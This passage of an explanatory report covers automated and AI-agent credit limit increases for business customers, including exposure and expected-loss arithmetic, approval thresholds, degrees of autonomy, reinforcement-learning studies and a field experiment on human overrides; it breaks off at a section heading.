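# AI agents that raise business customers' credit limits without human approval

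## Business credit limits and who may raise them

A credit limit is the most that a customer may owe a lender or supplier at one time. Setting it too low blocks orders the customer could have paid for, and setting it too high leaves the lender or supplier with a bigger unpaid bill if the customer fails. Customers owed US non-financial corporations about $5.8 trillion for goods and services at the end of 2025 and about $6.0 trillion a quarter later, according to Federal Reserve data cited in *AI in credit management*, a guide to supplier credit by the software vendor LeewayHertz.

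Traditionally, a person either approves each increase or writes fixed rules that software applies. Some lenders and suppliers now let software make the decision, and a few plan to give it to an AI agent, which is software that uses a machine-learning model to choose and carry out actions, such as changing a limit in a ledger. If nobody approves the change first, the lender may be exposed to a larger loss for months before anyone reviews it, and may later struggle to say who made the decision.

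### Four products and who bears the loss

With trade credit, a supplier delivers goods or services now and the customer pays later, usually after 30 to 120 days, according to the industry site Trade Finance Global. The credit limit caps the customer's unpaid invoices, and careful suppliers also count goods in transit and accepted orders not yet shipped. Many limits revolve, meaning that credit becomes available again as the customer pays. In an example from the credit bureau Experian, a hardware store uses all of a £5,000 line from a supplier, pays off £2,000, and can immediately order another £2,000 of materials without applying again.

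The World Bank primer *Trade Credit Insurance* explains that the supplier bears the loss if a customer does not pay. The supplier can pass part of that loss to an insurer, which sets an insured limit for each customer. Allianz Trade's *What is Trade Credit?* defines this limit as the most the insurer will pay if that customer defaults. Cover tends to stop at 80 or 90 per cent of the debt, and the insurer pays only if the supplier has met the conditions of the policy. *Trade credit insurance*, from Canada's state-owned business bank BDC, includes this requirement in its definition.

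The issuer of a corporate card pays the merchant, collects from the company whose employee used the card, and bears the loss if the company cannot pay. *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, treats the limit as the amount a bank is willing to risk on a customer. The handbook mostly covers consumer cards, but that idea applies equally to company cards.

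Business "buy now, pay later" lets a buyer pay for an order in scheduled payments, typically over 30 to 60 days. Often a finance company pays the seller soon after the sale and collects from the buyer. If the buyer does not pay, the finance company bears the loss unless it has a claim on the seller. If the seller funds the plan itself, the plan is trade credit under a newer name, and the seller bears the loss.

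In invoice finance, the finance company's customer is the seller rather than the buyer. A business hands its unpaid invoices to a funder and receives most of their value in advance. One limit caps the total the funder will advance to the business, and another caps how much it will advance against invoices owed by any single buyer. Under a contract with recourse, the business must repay the advance if its buyer does not pay, so the funder loses money only if the business fails as well. Without recourse, the funder bears the loss if the buyer fails. Funders usually want credit insurance before they advance anything, according to Trade Finance Global, so a single unpaid invoice can involve a seller, a funder and an insurer.

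### Limit, balance, undrawn amount and exposure

Suppose a timber merchant has given a joinery firm a credit limit of $100,000 and the firm owes $60,000. The $60,000 is the balance, and the remaining $40,000, which the firm may still draw, is the undrawn amount. Exposure is the amount the merchant could lose on the firm, counting both the balance and the undrawn amount.

How much of the undrawn amount to count is a matter of judgement. At worst the firm draws all of it and then fails, so exposure equals the limit. Banks often use a figure in between. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes standards for bank supervisors worldwide, has banks multiply the undrawn amount by a "conversion factor" in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, its rules for banks that estimate their own credit risk. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains this factor as the share of the undrawn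 amount that the customer would have drawn, and would still owe, at the moment of default. With a factor of 50 per cent, chosen here only for illustration, an increase to $150,000 has this effect:

| | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Balance | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Undrawn amount | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| Exposure, counting half the undrawn amount | $80,000 | $105,000 |
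| Exposure, counting all of it | $100,000 | $150,000 |

The joinery firm has bought nothing, and a report of unpaid invoices would look the same on both days, but exposure has risen by $25,000 on one count and $50,000 on the other. The higher count has some merit because a business in trouble tends to use up its available credit before it defaults. Unlike a bank with a binding commitment, a timber merchant can refuse the next order, but this protection is weaker if its order system automatically releases everything within the limit.

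When a merchant raises a customer's credit limit above the insured limit, its potential loss grows proportionally faster than it would without insurance. Suppose the merchant's policy pays 90 per cent of the debt up to an insured limit of $100,000. If the customer defaults owing $100,000, the merchant loses $10,000. If the merchant has raised its own limit to $150,000, the insurer has not raised the insured limit, and the customer defaults owing the full amount, the merchant loses $60,000.

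A lender forecasts its expected loss by multiplying exposure by the probability of default and the loss given default. Probability of default is the chance that a customer fails to pay within a stated period, usually a year. Loss given default is the share of the amount owed at default that the lender never recovers. If a lender is owed $80,000 and eventually recovers $48,000, the loss given default is 40 per cent.

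### The path of an increase

A credit limit increase starts with a request or a scheduled review. According to *Credit limit approval*, a description of the process for suppliers by the workflow vendor Moxo, the sales team usually makes the request because a customer's orders have outgrown its limit. A credit analyst then gathers the customer's payment history, credit bureau file, financial accounts and current exposure. Exposure should include related companies, and Moxo lists failing to check them as a common fault, along with using outdated accounts.

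The analyst, or a program, uses these data to work out a score, which ranks customers by how likely they are to pay, and then a recommended limit. The recommendation then goes to a named person for sign-off, the approval required before the change takes effect. That person can accept the recommendation, choose another figure or decline. A decision that departs from the software's recommendation is called an override. LeewayHertz advises credit departments to log the reason, approver and eventual outcome of each override, because a run of them can point to a faulty score or to commercial pressure on the approvers.

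Somebody then enters the new limit in the ledger, and the order system starts to release orders against it. Finally, the supplier tells the customer and its own sales team. Notice matters most when the decision goes against the customer. US law uses the term "adverse action" for a refusal of credit, or an unfavourable change to it, that triggers a duty to notify. A well-run department also records these steps in an audit log, a time-ordered record of what a system did, on what data and under whose authority.

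Card issuers often raise limits without a request from the customer. They score every open account, select a segment that has performed well and raise the limits across it, manually or automatically. The OCC handbook distinguishes these increases from over-limit approvals, in which the bank allows a single transaction that takes the balance above the limit. Under the handbook, banks should track and report over-limit approvals as exceptions. After an increase, spending up to the new limit is not an exception, so it does not appear in those reports.

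A person's right to approve credit comes from delegated authority, a written statement of who, or which system, may approve how much. A merchant might let an analyst approve limits up to $25,000 and a credit manager up to $100,000, and send anything larger to the finance director. Banks do much the same on a larger scale. The Basel Committee's *General credit risk management* (2026) describes a mix of individual signatures, joint signatures and committees, depending on the size and nature of the credit, with authority matched to the holder's expertise. Under the EBA's guidelines on loan origination, reproduced in the Open Risk Manual's *Credit Decision Making*, a bank's framework should set out the powers and limitations of each decision-maker "and of any automated models". An agent that may raise limits should therefore be listed in the same document as the analyst and the credit manager,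 with its own ceiling.

The Basel Committee also wants the staff who enter limits into the database to report to managers independent of both the people who bring in business and the people who approve credit. A false or careless increase then has to get past more than one person. An agent that gathers the data, chooses the limit and writes it to the ledger does all of these jobs, so an organisation that uses one has to restore the separation some other way.

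A common control on these agents is an approval threshold, the size or risk of a change above which a person must sign off. If the threshold is $10,000 and applies to each change separately, an agent can add $45,000 to one customer's limit through five increases of $9,000 without human review. A cumulative cap closes this gap by limiting the total of all increases over a period, for one customer or for the whole portfolio.

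When the EBA consulted on its guidelines, one respondent objected to restricting the number of approvals that staff could make under delegated authority. The respondent argued in its *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* that the number of approvals follows the volume of business, and that a restriction would slow down service to corporate clients without improving the decisions. This is a fair point for staff who answer customers' requests, but it is weaker for software that raises limits without a request, because the number of approvals then depends on how often the software runs.

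### Rule engine, model and agent

People use "automated" for three different kinds of software. The first is a rule engine, which applies conditions written in advance. For example, it might raise a customer's limit by 10 per cent if the customer has paid its last twelve invoices on time and the new limit stays under $50,000. The same inputs always give the same result, and an auditor can read the rule.

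A predictive model produces an estimate, which for the joinery firm might be a 2 per cent probability of default, but changes nothing by itself. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced new guidance for US banks in April 2026, makes roughly the same distinction. It defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes deterministic rule-based software, and the bulletin also places generative and agentic AI outside its scope as too new and fast-changing.

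An agent receives a goal, such as reviewing every account whose limit is holding up orders, and works out the steps while it runs. It may query the ledger, read a set of accounts, call the predictive model, decide that one invoice was late because of a dispute over damaged timber, and set a new limit. Agents are useful, and hard to check, because nobody lists these steps beforehand. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), an article for lawyers who advise corporate lenders, associates agents with problems of authority, access control, stopping rules and action logging, and predictive models with the more familiar problems of validation, drift and bias.

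In practice the three are nested, and one vendor's platform may contain them all. LeewayHertz recommends keeping exposure totals and authority thresholds as transparent fixed rules and using AI for work such as reading documents and drafting recommendations. This seems right for limit increases, because a threshold that exists only as an instruction to the agent works only if the agent interprets it correctly. A rule engine between the agent and the ledger can reject an oversized change whatever the agent concluded.

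### Four degrees of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces engineers' practice of grading automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Four levels of automation are enough for credit limits.

An agent that *recommends* prepares the case, and a person decides and enters the change. An agent that *acts after sign-off* can write to the ledger itself, but only after a named person has approved that particular change. The two look alike to the approver, but only the second agent could change a limit by mistake, because the first has no write access. An agent that *acts below a threshold* makes smaller or safer increases unaided and refers the rest to a person. An agent that *acts alone* never refers a change to a person, though a hard ceiling may still block some changes outright.

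*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also uses four levels, from pure assistance that needs the user's confirmation to "human-out-of-the-loop". The better-known scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, each named after the human's role. Its "approver" level is close to an agent acting below a threshold, and its "observer" level is close to an agent acting alone. The observer can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

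A credit threshold does not fully match the approver level. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an approver as someone the agent needs only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve, so referral depends on the agent noticing that it is stuck. A credit threshold should depend on the amount, because an agent that has misread a customer's accounts may meet no obstacle.

Moxo and LeewayHertz both describe more cautious degrees of autonomy, in which a person makes the final decision on a limit. Software can move from one degree to another without anyone deciding that it should. In an example from Legal 500, a bank buys a tool to transcribe accounts. The tool begins to flag problems, then drafts credit memos, and eventually the risk ratings change with its output while the credit policy still describes the old process. Sign-off can become a formality in the same way. *Levels of Autonomy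 for AI Agents* lists the prevention of "meaningless approvals" as an open problem. If an approver accepts every recommendation unread, an agent that is supposed to wait for sign-off is in effect acting alone.

### How an increase differs from a first approval

The Basel Committee tells banks to consider a first-time borrower's integrity, reputation and legal capacity, and to get to know the borrower before first extending credit. By the time of an increase, the customer has passed those checks, perhaps years ago, and the lender has a record of its payments. That record is good evidence, but only of how the customer handles smaller sums. A joinery firm that has reliably paid $60,000 has not yet shown that it can pay $150,000. The Basel Committee warns banks against granting credit simply because they know the borrower, and calls for a clear approval process for amending existing credits as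 well as for granting new ones.

A first approval also starts with an application, in which the customer says what it wants and supplies documents. If the lender initiates an increase, it may have no recent financial statements, no stated purpose and no sign that the customer needs the money. If the sales team initiates it, there is pressure to approve. The Basel Committee advises that limits should generally be "binding and not driven by customer demand", but a program that raises a limit whenever a customer's orders reach it lets demand drive the limit.

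A default may come months after the decision to raise a limit. Suppose the merchant raises the limit on 1 January and the joinery firm first goes above its old limit on 1 March, on 60-day terms. The invoice falls due on 30 April. If the merchant counts a debt as a default once it is 90 days overdue, the default comes on 29 July, almost seven months after the decision. Meanwhile, the software has been applying the same reasoning to other customers. The delay can be longer for cards. The OCC handbook says that many credit scores predict performance over 24 to 36 months, and that because waiting that long to check them may be unsafe, banks look for early signs at intervals from three months onwards.

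Cutting the limit back removes only the undrawn credit and leaves the balance unchanged. According to the OCC handbook, card issuers generally do not cut the limit on an account in good standing below what the customer already owes. If the joinery firm has used $140,000 of its new $150,000 limit when someone spots the mistake, the merchant can withdraw only the remaining $10,000 of credit.

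## How software chooses an increase and what it can cost

A lender can take back only unused credit, so it needs to estimate the loss before raising a limit. Software that raises limits usually combines such an estimate with fixed conditions. Aydin (2022), in *Consumption Response to Credit Expansions*, studied one such system at a large retail bank in Turkey. According to the online appendix, the software periodically reviews all existing cardholders and raises the limit of anyone who passes seven tests. The increase must have a positive expected value, counting the extra revenue and the risk of default. The customer must clear an internal risk score and have no missed payments on file. Enough months must have passed since the account opened and since the last increase. The customer must also have agreed in writing to automatic increases, and the existing limit must be less than four times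 the customer's stated income.

An auditor could check most of these tests by hand. The expected value is harder to check because it depends on forecasts of what the customer will do with the credit.

### The expected loss on an increase

A higher limit adds exposure equal to the added limit times the share of it that the customer will have drawn at the moment of default. If nothing else changes, the formula for expected loss then gives:

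expected loss on the increase = added limit × share drawn at default × probability of default × loss given default

A hypothetical lender has 2,000 business customers with a mean limit of $40,000. Its agent raises 500 of the limits by $10,000 each, which adds $5 million. If a customer that defaults has drawn 70 per cent of the added limit, and the lender loses 80 per cent of that amount, each default costs an extra $5,600. If each of the 500 customers has a 3 per cent probability of defaulting over the next year, about 15 will default, and the expected extra loss is $84,000.

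Suppose the lender's payment feed has stopped recording late payments. Every customer appears to pay on time, but the true probability of default among the 500 is 12 per cent. About 60 will default, and the expected loss is $336,000. The agent still calculates $84,000 because it uses a default probability of 3 per cent.

The increases also earn money. If sound customers draw half of the added limit on average, and the lender earns a margin of 8 per cent on that after its own costs, each sound customer brings in $400 a year. One default wipes out the margin from 14 sound customers. The increases therefore break even when one customer in 15 defaults, which is a probability of about 6.7 per cent:

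break-even probability = margin per sound customer ÷ (margin per sound customer + loss per default) = 400 ÷ (400 + 5,600)

| | 3% default | 12% default |
|---|---|---|
| Customers that default, out of 500 | 15 | 60 |
| Margin from customers that pay | $194,000 | $176,000 |
| Expected loss on the added limits | $84,000 | $336,000 |
| Result for the lender | $110,000 gain | $160,000 loss |

A lender can lose money even if its model is usually right, because a default costs far more than the lender earns from a customer that pays. If 10 per cent of customers were going to default, raising every limit would be the right decision nine times out of ten, and the lender would still make a loss. *Cost-sensitive learning* addresses this by giving more expensive mistakes more weight when a model is trained. *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025) proposes this method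 for Venezolano de Crédito, a Venezuelan bank whose committees have traditionally adjusted card limits by hand. For the invented lender, raising the limit of a customer that later defaults should count 14 times as heavily as refusing an increase to one that would have paid.

### How much of an increase customers draw

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions that defaulting customers draw 70 per cent and sound customers draw 50 per cent.

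Aydin's experiment shows how people respond to a higher limit. The Turkish bank had already approved 45,307 customers for an automatic increase, and Aydin had the bank's software withhold it from some of them at random. The trial registration lists 32,624 customers selected for increases and 12,683 who had to wait nine months. The average increase was $1,600, or 145 per cent of monthly income. Because the software chose at random who waited, later differences in borrowing between the groups should come from the limits.

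Aydin found that customers borrowed and spent 11 cents for each dollar of added limit in the first quarter, and 28 cents by the third year. Even customers far below their old limits borrowed more. According to the online appendix, 72 per cent of participants already had unused credit at least as large as the increase. A lender therefore cannot assume that customers with credit to spare will leave an increase unused. Aydin also reports in the appendix that limit increases at the bank were not linked to faster income growth over the next three years, so the extra debt did not generally go to people whose incomes were about to rise.

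All these results concern consumers. The trial also randomised 3,169 participants associated with small businesses, but Aydin excluded them to study personal debts. A business might respond faster than a consumer, particularly if its orders already bring it close to its credit limit.

*Distribution-valued Causal Machine Learning* (2025), another consumer study, estimated spending at credit limits from zero to 20,000. Across that range, spending rose by only 32 per cent at the 10th percentile and by more at the top of the distribution. The study suggests that platforms could promote more expensive products alongside higher limits. A supplier has a similar incentive because it profits from the goods as well as from any charge for credit. The profit on the goods lets it tolerate a higher default rate, provided it does not lose insurance cover on the larger debt.

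Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2009), in *EAD Calibration for Corporate Credit Lines*, measured how much of their undrawn credit firms drew before defaulting. They used Spain's national credit register, which covers corporate loan commitments above €6,000. Their sample includes 4,289 credit lines on which firms defaulted, with a median size of €48,000. On average, firms drew 48 per cent of the credit that was undrawn one year before default, 66 per cent of the credit undrawn two years before, and 76 per cent of the credit undrawn five years before. The invented lender's 70 per cent is therefore high for a default within a year, but reasonable for one two or three years away.

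In the year before default, firms with the smallest lines drew an average of 54 per cent of their remaining undrawn credit, compared with 38 per cent for firms with the largest. The average was 31 per cent on lines with collateral and about 52 per cent on lines without it.

These figures do not separately measure how firms use an increase. *Empirical Analysis of Corporate Credit Lines* (Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina, 2007), an earlier paper using the same register, treated a line with a raised limit as a new line. A firm that needed an increase because it had run out of credit may draw the added amount faster than the averages suggest. Customers could draw trade credit more slowly than the averages suggest, since a supplier can refuse an order from a customer that looks weak.

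The 2007 paper also partly supports the assumption that sound customers draw half. It reports median usage by non-defaulting firms as 43 per cent in one place and 47 per cent in another, compared with about 70 per cent for defaulting firms in the year of default. But these percentages are for the whole limit, and a customer that uses half of its existing limit may use much less of the next $10,000. Aydin measured the response to added credit, but only among consumers. The table shows how the break-even probability changes across these figures, with the loss held at 80 per cent and the margin at 8 per cent.

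| | Sound customers draw 50% of the increase | Sound customers draw 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulting customers draw 70% | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Defaulting customers draw 48% | 9.4% | 5.5% |

In the least favourable case, the lender makes a small profit if 3 per cent of customers default and a loss if 4 per cent do. Few lenders can estimate default risk that precisely for a group of 500 small businesses.

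### What the average hides

If the 500 customers default independently, each with a 3 per cent probability, the lender can expect about 7 to 23 defaults in roughly 19 years out of 20. Sixty defaults would be almost impossible. A data fault removes this protection against mass defaults because it can misstate the risk of every account at once, as happened with automated overdraft approvals at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

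Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the payment feed is faulty and that the true default probability is 12 per cent. This raises the expected loss only from $84,000 to $96,600. The average default probability is 3.45 per cent, well below the break-even point of 6.7 per cent, so the increases still look profitable. If the feed is faulty, however, the lender should expect to lose $160,000. Human approvers also make mistakes, but several analysts reading different files are less likely than the software to make the same mistake 500 times. They lose much of that advantage if they all rely on the same faulty feed.

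The loss also grows the longer the fault goes unnoticed. If the agent raises another 500 limits each month, after four months it will have raised the limits of all 2,000 customers and added $20 million of credit. At a 12 per cent default probability, the expected loss is then about $1.34 million. A lender that relies on defaults to find the fault could easily take longer than four months, because a customer may default more than six months after the increase.

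Banks can look for earlier signs of default. *Credit line usage, checking account activity, and default risk of bank borrowers* found that credit line usage, limit violations and cash inflows became abnormal about 12 months before default. These measures substantially improved default predictions and were especially helpful for monitoring small businesses. A supplier has less information because it cannot see its customer's bank account.

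An increase can also make a customer look less risky by lowering the share of its credit in use. A customer that owes $38,000 on a $40,000 limit is using 95 per cent of its credit. If an agent raises the limit to $50,000, usage drops to 76 per cent, although the customer's finances have not changed. An agent that treats lower usage as a sign of lower risk could mistake the effect of its own increase for an improvement, and repeated small increases could keep usage from rising high enough to signal trouble.

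#### Higher risk on the old balance

The loss formula assumes that the increase does not change the probability of default. But a customer that borrows more has larger payments to make, and if this makes the customer more likely to default, the lender can lose more on the old balance as well.

Suppose each of the 500 customers was using half of a $40,000 limit before the increase. A customer that defaults after drawing 70 per cent of the remaining $20,000 would owe $34,000 under the old limit, or $17 million across all 500 customers. If the increase raises the default probability from 3 to 4 per cent, the expected loss on this old exposure rises by $136,000, which is more than the $84,000 loss originally expected on the added credit. The expected loss on the added credit also rises, to $112,000. Together these come to $248,000, which is more than the $192,000 in margin from the increase.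 The increases lose money if they raise the default probability above about 3.7 per cent.

The one-point rise is an invented figure, and an increase could have the opposite effect. A sound business might use the credit to accept a profitable order or to get through a month when its own customers pay late. The lender needs to measure the effect, because a score calculated before the increase cannot show it.

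#### Bust-out fraud

In bust-out fraud, a customer builds up its credit limits intending to default. A fraudster might buy a dormant company, place small orders with several suppliers and pay every invoice early. Once the suppliers have raised the company's limits, the fraudster orders as much as possible from each of them, sells the goods for cash and disappears.

This fraud undermines each part of the loss estimate. The customer draws nearly all of its limit, the lender recovers almost nothing, and the customer defaults because the limit has become large enough to be worth stealing. The spotless payment record that earned the increases was part of the fraud. If five such customers start with limits of $5,000 and an agent raises them to $50,000, the lender loses $250,000, of which $225,000 comes from the increases. A 3 per cent default probability estimated from honest customers does not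 account for this risk.

Rules on timing, such as the Turkish bank's minimum wait between increases, slow the fraud. Fraud is also harder when outsiders cannot easily predict the software's decisions. According to the appendix, Aydin's model for predicting the bank's increases from their timing and customers' account activity identified only a third of those that occurred. That test used ordinary cardholders, though, and a fraudster can open several accounts and experiment. A credit analyst may notice a recent change of owner, or an order for goods the business has no use for. An AI agent could look for the same signs, but only if it has access to that information and someone has set it up to check.

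### Learning a limit policy by trial and error

A lender can also use *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns its own rule for raising limits. The program observes a situation, called the state, chooses an action, and receives a number, called the reward. It gradually changes its choices to collect more reward. Researchers call this program an agent, but unlike the AI agents described earlier, it cannot read a set of accounts or query a ledger. An AI agent could, however, use its recommendations.

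*Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* (Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to consumer credit cards issued by Rappi, a Latin American delivery and payments app. The state describes one customer's credit use, payments and spending over three months, along with missed payments, the current limit and the interest rate. It also includes how much decisions already made about other customers have changed the company's total provisions, the money set aside for expected losses, so the program can become stricter as expected losses build up.

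The program can only hold the limit or raise it by a fixed percentage. Almost all of Rappi's past increases had used the same percentage, so the data could not show how customers would respond to a different one.

Holding the limit earns a reward of zero. Raising it earns the difference in expected profit over the next three months between raising and holding. After cancelling the terms that are the same in both cases, the formula is:

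reward for raising = 3 × monthly interest rate × (predicted balance if raised − predicted balance if held) × (1 − probability of default) − added limit × conversion factor × probability of default × loss given default

The term after the minus sign is the expected loss derived earlier, where the conversion factor is the share drawn at default. Suppose a customer with a $500 limit receives a $100 increase and pays 4 per cent interest a month. The predicted balance is $30 higher with the increase, the conversion factor is 50 per cent and the loss given default is 80 per cent. If the default probability is 5 per cent, the extra interest is worth $3.42 and the expected loss is $2.00, so the reward is $1.42. If the default probability is 10 per cent, the reward falls to −$0.76.

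#### The simulator

Rappi could not sensibly train the program on live customers, because it would have had to grant increases almost at random and wait three months to see each result. The researchers instead used the records of 12,258 cardholders from the second half of 2021, including 3,290 limit increases, to build a simulator that predicts how customers respond. The simulator first predicts whether a customer will carry no balance, a small one or a larger one, and then estimates the amount.

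The simulator's balance predictions were rough. On test data, the errors added up to 54 per cent of the total balances, and the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was $132. In the invented example above, the reward at a 5 per cent default probability would turn negative if the predicted $30 difference were $13 too high. Some of the errors probably cancel out when the simulator compares raising a customer's limit with holding it, but the reported accuracy covers only the balances, not the difference between them.

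Data from the app, such as order history and the number of saved addresses, barely improved these predictions, so Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues used only financial data in the final simulator.

#### Double Q-learning

The program learned through an algorithm called *Double Q-learning*. The simpler version, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry for each combination of state and action. The entry, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and making the best choices afterwards. After each decision, the program updates the entry:

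Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in that state. The step size α controls how far the entry moves toward the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ sets the weight on later rewards. The researchers used α = 0.01 and γ = 1. If an entry is 100, the reward is 5 and the best entry for the next state is 110, the target is 115 and the entry moves to 100.15. During training, the program chose a random action one time in ten to keep testing alternatives.

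Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it always uses the highest estimate. If two actions are each worth 0 but the table lists them at 5 and −5, the algorithm uses 5. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by keeping two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and randomly choosing which one to update each time. When it updates Q₁, it uses Q₁ to select the best next action but takes that action's value from Q₂. The roles swap when it updates Q₂.

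The program trained on 11,101 customers who were up to date with their payments. It went through all of them about 3,000 times, in a new random order each time. In the simulator, it earned more than policies of raising everyone's limit, raising no one's, choosing at random, or raising the limit of everyone without arrears. It also beat two policies based on credit bureau scores and a model of Rappi's own past decisions.

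The final policy raised limits for 19 per cent of customers. It favoured people who used 20 to 40 per cent of their credit and usually repaid more than 90 per cent of what they owed, and it rarely chose anyone with two missed payments in three months. It also favoured customers who paid higher interest rates.

This result is promising, but the program was trained and tested in the same simulator, so it could have benefited from any simulator error that favoured increases. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues describe the comparison as a simulated experiment and recommend that a human analyst take part in every final decision.

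### A two-year simulation at Advanzia Bank

In the Rappi study, each step of training moves to another customer within the same quarter, so the program never learns how one increase affects the next decision about the same person. In *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*, Bousoulas and Grassitelli (2025) of Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg followed 1,000 simulated customers for 24 months. They modelled the customers on German cardholders with weak or slightly weak credit records. Starting limits ranged from €100 to €500, and the maximum was €10,000.

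At each decision, the program could hold the limit or raise it by one of nine percentages, up to 40 per cent. The state included the customer's default probability over the current period and over 12 months, credit use, recent trend in credit use and current limit. The reward was revenue minus loss, added up across customers and months:

revenue = limit × share used × (1 − probability of default) × interest rate

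loss = limit × share used × probability of default × (1 − recovery rate)

Bousoulas and Grassitelli compared two learning methods, Double DQN and actor–critic, with a conventional optimiser that calculated the most profitable limits for the same simulated customers. Double DQN works like Double Q-learning but replaces the tables with neural networks, which can handle states that vary continuously. An actor–critic program uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good the current state is.

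| | Optimiser | Double DQN | Actor–critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit over 24 months | €458,000 | €349,000 | €312,000 |
| Monthly profit after the early period | about €31,000 | about €24,000 | about €27,000 |

The actor–critic program lost more money than Double DQN early on because it gave large increases to some high-risk accounts, but it later earned more each month. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of more than €380,000 for the best program, which does not match the results table. Based on the table, the programs earned 76 and 68 per cent of the optimiser's profit. The study did not compare the programs with the bank's existing method or with the behaviour of real customers.

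The simulator also makes large increases look attractive. With the example values in the paper, a low-risk customer whose limit quadruples uses twice as large a share of it, so the balance grows eightfold. Near the maximum limit, that customer would immediately draw about 60 cents of each added euro, whereas Aydin's participants had drawn 28 cents of each added dollar by the third year. The optimiser took limits to the €10,000 maximum, and the two programs ended at about €8,400 and €8,800. Customers started at no more than €500, but the permitted steps compound quickly, and ten increases of 40 per cent multiply a limit by about 29.

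### What the simulations cannot learn

Neither simulator lets an increase change the customer's probability of default. The Rappi study uses a figure calculated before the program acts, whether or not the limit rises. Advanzia's simulator lets the probability change over time, but a separate model determines those changes without considering the limit. Bousoulas and Grassitelli point out that this separation lets risk staff check the default model independently. But because an increase doesn't affect the probability of default, the programs cannot account for the extra loss on the old balance, which came to $136,000 for the invented lender. Advanzia's simulator does reduce the recovery rate as limits grow, so it includes part of the cost of a larger debt.

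The programs also cannot learn when to cut a limit, because they can only hold or raise it. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues left out cuts partly because cuts could hurt the company's reputation. But withdrawing unused credit is one of the few ways a business lender can limit the damage after discovering a mistake.

Past data can also mislead the Rappi simulator because the company did not choose customers for increases at random. It pursued increases aggressively for those it considered most valuable. These customers might have borrowed more anyway, in which case the simulator would attribute too much of the extra interest to the higher limit. The simulated customers also do not act strategically, so none of them behaves well to get a larger limit and then defaults. A program trained on them would not learn from them to guard against this scheme, known as bust-out fraud.

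The reward formula could work for business credit, but the learned policies should not be reused there without new data. A company's borrowing depends on orders, stock and late payments from its own customers, and neither study models these. A supplier would also need to account for its profit on the goods and its insurer's limits.

A lender could measure the effect of increases on default by withholding some at random, as the Turkish bank did for Aydin's trial. But a trial needs about 5,300 customers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the default rate from 3 to 4 per cent, using the usual 5 per cent significance test. The invented lender has 2,000 customers in total, so it would have to pool its results with other lenders or run the trial for several years.

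## Field studies of human review in machine-assisted lending

A lender too small to run such a trial will probably rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have studied how well this works at several lenders, though the software in each case was a predictive model or an automated underwriting system, not an AI agent. Some studies compare a model with people who work without it. Others are closer to sign-off, because a person can see the model's figure and change it.

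### A slider for trade creditors

The experiment most closely related to business credit limits took place on Credit2B, a platform that pools payment records from suppliers. A supplier that joins must upload all its customers' unpaid invoices every month. In return, it receives a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line for each customer. The score comes from a neural network that predicts whether the customer will pay on time. The platform calculates a maximum line from the volume of trade, recommends it for customers with a perfect score, and reduces it for those with lower scores.

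In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers on the platform that together sold to almost 500,000 customers. On 30 November 2018, the platform gave a random half of the suppliers a slider next to each recommended credit line. The slider started at the model's figure, and the user could drag it towards "conservative" or "aggressive". These suppliers were told by email, webinar and banner to use it if they had information about a customer that the model lacked. The other suppliers saw the recommended line as before. Neither group knew about the experiment.

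People made the credit decisions at suppliers in both groups, and many could already depart from the recommended limit. But some had to follow it, and others needed a senior manager's approval to exceed it. Most suppliers used the platform's credit report as the paperwork for granting credit. Moving the slider changed the limit shown on that report, so a credit officer could use the report to document a different limit. At some suppliers, the slider may therefore have let credit officers skip a senior manager's approval.

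The platform did not save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues compared what each customer owed with the recommended line. The two differed by about 51 per cent on average before the experiment. This gap rose more among suppliers with the slider. The paper reports the difference as 18 per cent, but its regression table shows 18 percentage points. Total credit did not change detectably, so these suppliers mainly moved credit from some customers to others. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores.

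Over the next two months, late payment fell on average by 13 per cent more for suppliers with the slider than for the control group, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. The average Experian score of their customers, weighted by the amount of credit, also rose by 2 to 3 points more.

The improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, which are hard for an outsider to assess. For public companies, and for private companies on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter, the slider made no clear difference. Costello and colleagues infer that the model already learns enough about these companies from public sources. That is plausible, but companies with social media accounts may also differ from those without in size, age or line of business.

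The slider appears to have worsened outcomes for contested customers, those that bought from more than the median number of suppliers. Relative to the control group, their late payments rose, although this result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and their Credit2B scores fell by 1.2 points. The fall in their Experian scores was not statistically significant.

Suppliers with the slider also had a 68 per cent larger rise in orders. Costello and colleagues suggest that these suppliers accepted more risk to win business. However, the order data cover each supplier as a whole, so they cannot show whether the contested customers placed the extra orders. The estimate is also imprecise. Such a large rise is hard to reconcile with unchanged total credit, because Costello and colleagues assume that customers use all the interest-free credit they can get.

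#### Another reading of the slider

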